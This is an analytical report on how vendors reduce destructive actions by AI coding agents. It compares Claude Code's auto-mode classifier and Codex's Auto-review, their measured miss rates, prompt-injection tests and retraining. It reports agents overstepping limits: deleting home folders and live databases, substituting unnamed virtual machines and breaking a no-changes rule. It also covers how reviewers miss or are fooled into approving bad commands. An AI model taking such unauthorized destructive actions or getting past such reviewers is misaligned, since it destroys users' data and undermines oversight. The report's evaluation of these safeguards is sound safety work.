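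This reviewer receives more evidence than Claude Code's. Its condensed transcript usually includes the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, but rarely does. If it denies a request, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try to get the same result another way. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

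| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Skips | Most file reads, and edits inside the project | Everything the sandbox already permits |
| Receives the agent's explanations | No | Visible updates only |
| Receives tool output | No, apart from special cases such as `git status` | Yes, where relevant |
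| Response to repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Model at launch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |

### A harness repair made from a trained model

Both reviewers are trained models, but adding one is a harness repair because the coding agent's weights stay the same. The agent may still propose the same deletion, but another model reviews it before the harness runs it.

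Vendors can adjust a reviewer without retraining it. Anthropic's classifier follows a written template in which customers can edit the trusted locations, block rules and exceptions. OpenAI keeps its default policy in Codex's public code, and companies can replace part of that policy. A vendor that learns of a new kind of accident can add a rule as soon as someone has written and tested it.

The reviewer's skill still comes from training. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. Anthropic has since moved its classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. A new model can therefore improve the harness even if its developer never trained it to delete less.

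At launch, a Claude Code session could use Sonnet 4.6 as both agent and reviewer. A reviewer running the same model can still help because it has different instructions and receives different text. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge one proposed action.

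### What the vendors' first tests measured

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real overeager actions, of which it missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused or a later check had flagged each of the 52 actions, so the set leaves out overeager actions that went unnoticed.

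The second stage, which does the reasoning, accounts for much of both results. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls, about 850, but it missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions. If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. Most developers would probably accept that trade in an ordinary project, but not if the extra action could delete a customer database.

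In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm, so fixing this fault may require a better model.

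At a wrong-block rate of 0.4 percent per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong block. Wrong blocks alone could therefore produce a figure like the one Anthropic reports for Gusto, a customer, where about 10 percent of sessions included a denial. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". Individual cases are more persuasive. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

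OpenAI illustrated Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. In manual approval mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

The snapshot shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or how many of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox destroyed something useful. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This figure measures agreement with users, who may have approved some of the requests carelessly.

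OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases because its ordinary traffic contains few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions, including irreversible operations, and missed 9.7 percent. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent, but it was tested on a small set of real actions, so these results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

OpenAI's headline result on artificial prompt injection cases was 99.3 percent, but this excludes some categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. With all categories included, the result was 90.2 percent. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed cases in the omitted categories mainly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that its researchers often agreed. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to make the reviewer approve commands it should have denied, and the company warns against treating Auto-review as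 a guarantee of security.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For Anthropic's largest test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

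The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how many commands only the testers or only auto mode caught, and subtraction gives the numbers that both caught and that neither caught.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
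| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone let 116 commands through. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have reduced that to 110, so adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little here. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the missed commands were probably also harder for people to recognize.

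The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who saw 50 prompts may have worked differently from those who saw fewer. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor overall result, because even fresh testers missed about 83 percent. If they had all kept up the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

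The setting may explain more, since the testers had no data of their own to lose and didn't know the project as its owner would. A developer who sees the name of the company's live database in a command has a reason to stop that the testers didn't have. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval by people with little at stake is weak protection, but it doesn't measure the detection rate for developers working on their own systems.

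The planted command was also easier to catch than many real accidents. Anthropic describes overeager actions as reasonable problem-solving taken too far, which is harder to recognize than a clearly dangerous command with nothing leading up to it. Each tester faced only one such command, and Anthropic didn't publish how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 cases behind the 89 percent figure were far less varied than their number suggests.

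Anthropic also did not publish how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent rate from the earlier test makes it unlikely that auto mode scored well by blocking everything, but that rate comes from different commands.

Users may also differ widely around the 13.6 percent average. If careful users caught 95 percent of dangerous commands and the rest caught 5 percent, about one user in ten would have to be careful to produce that average. Switching everyone to a reviewer that catches 89 percent would then help the other nine considerably and leave the careful user slightly worse off.

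### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database counts as a 7.

At severity 7 or above, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. The comparison is a useful addition to the experiment because the sessions were from real projects, where actions had consequences.

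But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The reported rates would give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged equal numbers, auto mode would be much better. Anthropic gave only the percentages, so either case is possible.

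Users also chose their own modes. A cautious developer might keep manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes are more severe, and use auto mode for everything else. That would raise the harm rate of manual sessions even if the approval prompts worked well. The grader could have made mistakes too, and Anthropic published no check of the grader's ratings against human judgment.

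### What outside testers found

Anthropic paid for or collaborated on some of the outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

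Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. But with Claude Code's permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so the reviewer added very little to the models' own resistance in this test.

The results for Codex show a larger effect from the harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. The model was the same, so the drop came from the reviewer and the sandbox together. The test used a custom browser connection without either vendor's own browser safeguards. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The attacks included data theft and fraud, so the test provides little evidence about accidental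 deletion.

The first independent evaluation was much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in simulated systems. In one group of tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while similar jobs belong to other people. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

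Auto mode missed 115 unauthorized actions, 51 of which it never reviewed. The simulated systems kept some of their records in files inside the project, and the agent often changed those files directly, which auto mode doesn't check. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions that did reach it, or 70.3 percent, and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

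Ji and colleagues say their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ordinary work contains far fewer such requests. But Anthropic says auto mode should handle vague clean-up requests, and in the branch clean-up tasks, 17 of the 22 unauthorized actions got through. A model graded the actions, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and added many rules since April, so the rate may be lower now. Claude Code still runs most edits inside the project without review.

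*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied commands whose effects depend on other files. For example, `make clean` follows instructions in a project file, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that receives only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

Of 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm, 14.8 percent ended harmfully with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval. Of 102 tasks in which the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7 percent ended harmfully with auto mode and 71.6 percent with no approval. These results apply to auto mode's design more than to the product Anthropic sells, because Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which may account for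 some of the difference.

Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a disposable copy of the workspace and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this method, the harmful share fell to 10.0 percent on the first set and 6.9 percent on the second. The method wrongly blocked only 2 percent of harmless versions of the second set's tasks. It can't reverse effects outside the copy, such as a deletion on a remote server, so the copy needs to be cut off from the network. Wu and colleagues designed both the method and the second set of tasks, so others need to confirm the result.

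The comparison excludes Auto-review because most of the harms in its tasks happen inside the workspace, where Codex's default sandbox allows harmful commands without sending them to the reviewer. Codex users therefore still depend on the model's behavior and on backups to protect the files they are working on.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic says auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan on 24 March 2026. Developers had to turn it on with a startup option, and it was off by default in the desktop app. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported at the time that Anthropic still recommended running Claude Code in a sandbox. The mode became generally available on 10 July.

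Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on 7 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, though some would be asked once whether to switch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and on outside cloud platforms, where Anthropic planned to make it the default over the following month.

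Willison replied the next day that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is closer to using a sandbox than to improving the reviewer.

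Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code later made auto mode the default on every plan, including Enterprise, and on the outside cloud platforms. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found the default on only three plans in a check on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, and administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced a separate extension of auto mode to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before the same change reached their organizations. For an Enterprise developer, Claude Code may therefore already start in auto mode in a terminal while other Claude apps still require approval.

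Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A user who wants that check now has to switch out of auto mode or write an ask rule for the relevant commands. Ask rules still apply in auto mode.

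## How OpenAI divided two Codex repairs between model and harness

Codex's Full Access mode has no sandbox or automated reviewer, so whether a user's data survives depends almost entirely on the commands the model writes. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and data, and at least one was using this mode. Within days, OpenAI announced three repairs, all to the harness. In October 2025, it had responded to a smaller data-loss fault by promising one repair to the harness and another to future models.

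### October 2025: deleting a file in order to edit it

In autumn 2025, more and more users complained that Codex had become worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo), who leads the Codex team, published the team's findings on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The investigators found several small causes and no single large one. The small causes included some older hardware and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. One finding involved lost files.

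Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model writes a patch that lists the lines to remove and add, usually with a few unchanged lines to show where the edit belongs. If the model gets one of those lines wrong, the patch may not match the file, and the harness prompts the model to try again.

Some users reported that the model instead deleted the file and created it again with the new contents. If both steps succeed, the file ends up as intended. But if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion, or the second patch also fails, the file is gone. Git can restore the last version the user committed, but not the changes made since then.

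OpenAI planned to repair both the model and the harness. It would train future models not to delete files in this way and, in the meantime, "land immediate mitigations in the coming week to limit high-risk sequences of edits".

Tibo did not describe these limits. A harness could refuse to delete a file right after a patch to it has failed, or keep the old file until the new one is complete. Suppose the model deletes and replaces a file in one of every 1,000 edits, and one in 50 of those replacements fails halfway. One edit in 50,000 then loses a file. Training that halves the number of deletions would reduce this to one in 100,000. A harness that keeps the old file until the new one is complete would prevent nearly all of these losses, even if the model attempted as many deletions. But if it controlled only `apply_patch`, it would miss deletions made with shell commands.

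It is unclear whether OpenAI released the limits within the week. The next month it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained with simulated users to preserve edits the user made while the agent worked. A model could learn to do that and still delete and recreate a file nobody else had touched, so the better test scores don't show that OpenAI had repaired this fault.

OpenAI divided the work differently for other faults in the same investigation. Codex became less accurate when it condensed a long conversation several times, so the team changed how the harness condensed conversations and added a warning to users. When users complained that tasks took too long, the team found that the model sometimes retried a step with increasingly long time limits. Tibo said OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be very persistent and was working on better models for long-running processes. Persistence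 became a more serious problem with GPT-5.6.

### July 2026: three reports of lost data

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026. By 15 July, eWeek had collected complaints about Sol from three people.

Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, and he acknowledged using full-access mode. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the agent finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered them from backups. Bruno Lemos, another developer, lost the contents of a live production database. His screenshot showed the agent reporting that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables.

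Willison (2026) reproduced Sottiaux's explanation of the deletions on 16 July. After investigating "a handful of reports", Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly occurred in full-access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to redefine the `HOME` variable to create a temporary folder, but deleted the real home folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

On macOS and Linux, `HOME` holds the location of the user's home folder, where most people keep their documents and settings. Developers sometimes point it at an empty folder while they test a program, so that the test can't change their real settings. Afterwards they delete that folder.

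Sottiaux didn't specify which step failed, but the mistake is easy to make. An agent might set `HOME` to `/tmp/test-home` in one command, run a test, and later clean up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`. If the cleanup runs in a new shell, `HOME` has its original value again, and the same command deletes the user's home folder instead of the test folder. The damage comes from deleting the folder whose location the variable holds. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* at one point describes the error as clearing the variable, which wouldn't itself delete any files.

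This explanation fits Shumer's case well. Sottiaux doesn't name him in it, but Techzine connects the two. It may not fit Kudish's case, because he blamed a bad path given to a subagent. It can't explain what happened to Lemos, because deleting a home folder doesn't run integration tests. These tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty database tables so that each test starts clean. If they connect to the live database instead of a test copy, they empty the real tables.

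Vaughan (2026) claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode and none with the sandbox or approval prompts on. This is plausible for home folders, because the default sandbox normally blocks deletions there. But Sottiaux said only that full-access mode was the most common situation, and of the three people in eWeek's article, only Shumer is reported to have acknowledged using it. People who lose a few files inside a project may also restore them from Git and never post about it.

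### What OpenAI had measured before the release

OpenAI had warned in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In simulations of internal coding sessions, like those OpenAI had used for GPT-5.5, Sol took actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of Sol's real work inside the company showed an increase of similar size.

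OpenAI presents this comparison in a chart, and its text says only that the absolute rates remain low. The 0.01 percent it had reported for GPT-5.5 in April gives a rough idea of the starting point, but OpenAI warns that the severity scales aren't directly comparable. If the rate had doubled to 0.02 percent, one final turn in 5,000 would have reached level 3. An individual user might never see such a turn, but a service that handled a million turns a day would produce 200 of them daily, only some of which would involve deleted data.

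The simulation was also imperfect. A judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the destructive actions test, failing to protect the user's work in 17 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent. But the test is built around conflicting edits, so it might not detect a mistake with `HOME`.

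In one internal case of Sol going beyond the user's intent, a user authorized it to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them in one location, it substituted three others without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Some uncommitted work may have been lost. OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that any action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributes.

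When Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, it had selected them itself, and the command worked as intended. In the `HOME` accidents, by contrast, the model apparently meant to delete a temporary folder, but the command deleted the home folder instead. A check that recognizes home folders would have stopped the `HOME` accidents but not the virtual machine deletions. To catch those, a reviewer would have to compare the machines in the command with the ones the user named.

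The card also reports that a monitor given only Sol's written reasoning detected destructive actions much better than it had with GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI could use such a monitor to catch more deletions, but Auto-review doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

### When each repair arrived

Sottiaux accepted that the deletions were a fault even in full-access mode. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he said OpenAI was updating the developer message, guiding more users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the harness. He said such accidents happened "extremely rarely" and promised a detailed post-mortem in the following days.

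On 20 August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short briefing based on The Decoder's reporting, described two changes. Deletion commands now verified their target before running, and OpenAI had closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode by accident. OpenAI had released both changes by then, possibly earlier.

An undated Daily News summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reduce destructive behavior. This training repair remains unconfirmed without OpenAI's promised post-mortem.

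| Repair | Date | What it changes in the failure | Help for users who stay in full-access mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised developer message | Announced in mid-July 2026 | The model should stop using `HOME` for temporary folders | Yes, if the model complies |
| Steering users to safer modes | Announced in mid-July; accidental route to full access closed by 20 August | The sandbox or Auto-review can stop the deletion | None |
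| Extra deletion checks | Announced in mid-July as harness safeguards; reported in place by 20 August | The harness can stop a deletion aimed at the wrong folder | Probably yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Undated and unconfirmed | The model should propose fewer destructive commands | Yes, once they use the retrained model |

### What the repairs do in full-access mode

The developer message is part of the model's input in every permission mode, so revising it can help people who keep full access. Daily News reports that OpenAI instructed Codex to avoid reusing system variables such as `HOME`. This could make a mistake less harmful as well as less likely. If the agent stores its temporary folder's path in `TEST_DIR` instead, and a later shell has no value for that variable, `rm -rf "$TEST_DIR"` deletes nothing, whereas the same mistake with `HOME` deletes the user's files. The new name isn't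 safe in every command, though, because `rm -rf "$TEST_DIR"/*` would try to delete everything on the disk if the variable had no value.

The instruction also works only if the model follows it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to protect data without the extra cautionary prompting that earlier models received, then revised the developer message about a week after publishing the card. It isn't clear whether the revision restored any of the earlier wording, but OpenAI evidently didn't want to rely on training alone to fix this fault.

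Steering people towards safer modes helps only those who switch. OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex*, already described the default sandbox in March 2026, so OpenAI had protection against most home-folder deletions months before the accidents. The repair was to persuade people to use it. Even the sandbox would probably not help someone who starts Codex in the home folder, because that folder then becomes the workspace.

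Some people also had practical reasons to leave the sandbox. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum thread from before GPT-5.6, a user said he turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. He later found that 240 GB had disappeared from one of his drives. A reminder about safer modes might not have persuaded him while the sandbox was blocking ordinary work.

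Auto-review may be easier for such users to accept because it interrupts them less. According to Slashdot, Sottiaux said it checks for high-risk actions of this kind and rejects them, but it does not always catch them. It missed 9.7 percent of overeager actions in OpenAI's own tests.

Preventing accidental switches into full-access mode protects people who meant to keep the sandbox, but those who choose the mode deliberately have to rely on the other repairs.

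For them, the check on deletion commands is probably the most valuable repair, because it doesn't depend on a change of mode or on the model following its instructions. Renascence reports that the check applies to any deletion command, which suggests that it also works in full-access mode, though the briefing doesn't say so.

To stop the `HOME` mistake, the check has to find the folder that the variable refers to when the deletion runs. The harness can't do this reliably from the command alone, because `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the earlier example is safe while the variable refers to `/tmp/test-home` and dangerous once it has its original value. The harness could compare the actual location with a list of protected folders, or allow automatic clean-up only in folders that the agent created. The list would stop the `HOME` mistake but might miss a deletion from another folder full of photographs.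 The stricter rule would catch both but also block many deletions that users had requested.

Commentators disagreed about whether the original fault belonged to the model or to Codex. Willison called it "a pretty gnarly Codex bug", and Renascence described a clean-up routine that ran in the wrong place. Sottiaux said the model made the mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. If he is right, the deletion check is a harness repair for a model error, and OpenAI could prevent some of the damage without first making the model reliable.

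Retraining could cover more cases than a check on deletion commands, because the model might also learn to avoid destructive Python programs and database commands. OpenAI had already said in the system card that reducing actions beyond the user's intent was a major focus of research for future models, and that its post-training team was involved. This makes the claim in Daily News plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 after the deletions or how much any new training helped.

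### The database and later accidents

None of the repairs clearly addresses Lemos's loss. An instruction about `HOME` doesn't affect database tests, and a check on file-deletion commands would probably let the tests run because the command only starts a test program. The default sandbox would block access to a remote database while network access is off. But a developer whose tests need a database might turn the network on or approve an exception, and the tests could then clear the live tables. A separate test database, with credentials that can't change the live one, would be a more direct repair.

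Reports of destructive behavior continued with later models. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, an unverified report by lasertiger on Codex's public issue tracker, describes an accident with the model gpt-6-sol that cost more than $10,000. Systemd starts and manages services on many Linux computers. A single complaint can't show whether such accidents became more or less common after July. But if the account is accurate, a check that covers only home folders and deletion commands could easily have missed the damage.

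## What each kind of repair costs and earns a vendor

OpenAI announced changes to the Codex harness within days of users reporting the July 2026 deletions. The only report of retraining remains unconfirmed. Harness changes are usually faster than retraining, and the two kinds of repair also differ in who can make them, which products they affect, what the vendor can promise, and what else they change.

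| | Retraining | Harness repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually months, until a new model is ready | Often days, once the vendor knows the cause |
| Who can make it | The model's developer, or a company that adapts an open model | The company that makes the product |
| Reach | Every product that adopts the new model | Every model used in that product |
| Possible promise | Fewer dangerous attempts | A firm block on certain actions, if the boundary doesn't depend on a model's judgment |
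| Side effects | Changes in unrelated behavior | Interruptions, failed commands and sometimes worse answers |

### Time

Two weeks after Lemkin posted about his deleted database, Replit (2025) listed two related changes in its 1 August changelog. The agent could now consult Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database pane made it easier to tell development databases from production ones. Separate development and production databases were still in beta and due to reach all users within a few weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

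Finding the cause can take longer than fixing it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three harness changes. Anthropic took four days to withdraw an instruction to keep answers short, 15 days to fix a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and 34 days to reverse a lower default for how long the model thinks. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

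Retraining has a further delay, because a vendor may discover a fault after the next model has started training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. OpenAI wasn't alarmed, and it traced the cause to a training reward only after releasing GPT-5.4 in March. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it also overused the word, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer message as a stopgap.

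Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, retrains much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its own model, Composer, on real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

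This method would probably work less well against rare deletions. If one cycle covers a million sessions and the agent wrongly deletes data in one of every 100,000, training has only ten examples to learn from. It has even fewer if users discover the damage days later, because most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit.

### Who can change the model

Replit announced in its changelog of 23 May 2025, two months before Lemkin's accident, that its agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4 appears to have been an optional upgrade. In a Replit forum thread titled *Who is going to pay $5 or more per prompt!?*, users complained that it cost five times as much.

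Lemkin seems to have used both, which fits The Stack's report of a combination. According to heise online, the agent was apparently running on Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4, for cost and performance reasons, by the time it admitted breaking his rule against unapproved changes. Sonnet 4 is therefore the most likely source of the destructive command, but the evidence is about which model was running at the time of the admission, not when the command was run. Other models may also have handled parts of the work, since someone replied in another forum thread, *When Claude 4.0?*, that the agent used Claude 4 "for the parts" that had used an earlier model.

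Both models belonged to Anthropic, so Replit couldn't retrain either one in response. In January 2025, Semafor had described Replit's main advantage as the software around the model, although Masad still planned to fine-tune larger models with Replit's data. In Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, similarly says that "models are like the car engine" and that Replit builds the car around it.

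A company in this position can still switch models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and the next day Replit (2026) listed it in its changelog as the model behind the agent's Power mode. By 31 July, Replit let users choose the agent's main model from a list that varies by organization. If one model deletes too much, Replit can offer another, but it can only choose among behaviors its suppliers have already trained.

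A supplier can also stop providing its models to a vendor. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia, the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI added that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, partly to ensure that an integration "provides for safety at scale".

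Cursor would keep its harness after the shutoff, along with any checks built into it, but would lose whatever caution OpenAI had trained into the models. Developers could still connect Cursor to supported OpenAI models with their own keys. In *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC expects OpenAI's decision to push vendors to integrate models and harnesses more tightly.

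Cursor is less exposed than a company that only buys access to a model. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further, including on how it communicates and how much effort it spends on a task. Open weights let a product company retrain a model it didn't create, if it can afford the data, computing power and staff.

### Reach

Retraining can help people who have never used the model developer's own products. If Anthropic trained Claude to check that a folder exists before moving files into it, Replit's users would benefit as soon as Replit adopted the new model.

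A harness repair usually affects only one vendor's products. Anthropic's three faults of spring 2026 affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Companies that connected their own harnesses directly to Anthropic's models were unaffected, and they would not have benefited from a new safety check in Claude Code either. Within a product, a harness change can affect several models, as the instruction to keep answers short affected three.

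The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses, which limits how well retraining carries over between them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests with four agent products and six models. One test asks the agent to tidy a folder containing obvious trash and an old settings file that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7 percent in the other products.

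The researchers had turned off the permission checks, so the gap came from other parts of the harness. Changing the model within a single harness also moved the rate, by up to 15.9 percentage points.

*SNARE*, a follow-up study by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), ran 10,000 tests with four agents and five models. It attributed 56 percent of the variation in overeager behavior to the harness, 21 percent to the model and 23 percent to particular combinations of the two. These shares depend on which agents and models the researchers chose, and they don't measure what a vendor could achieve by retraining one model specifically to avoid deletions.

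The two studies conflict on which harness is safer. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, but the highest single rate in the second, 57.2 percent with the model GLM-5. The second study used other models and deliberately ran more of the scenarios that had already caused trouble, which may explain part of the reversal. Both studies also count reading sensitive files as overeager, so their rates don't measure data loss. They give good evidence that the harness matters, but they don't show which vendor has the best one.

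The first study also found a simple way to reduce overeager actions. Claude Code took none in a set of matched scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, compared with a rate of 17.1 percent without that text. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test design, because an agent that is told the boundary doesn't have to infer it. Vendors could also use it as a repair, but someone has to write the boundary for each task, and users rarely do.

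### What a vendor can promise

Masad could claim that separate databases would "categorically" prevent another accident like Lemkin's, according to Tom's Hardware. The protection is incomplete because Replit still carries structural changes over to the live database at publication, but Replit can add an approval step at that specific point.

A vendor can't promise that a retrained model will never take a particular destructive action. OpenAI can report that GPT-5.5 avoided destructive actions in 90 percent of test runs, but it can give a customer only a probability that the model won't delete a particular database.

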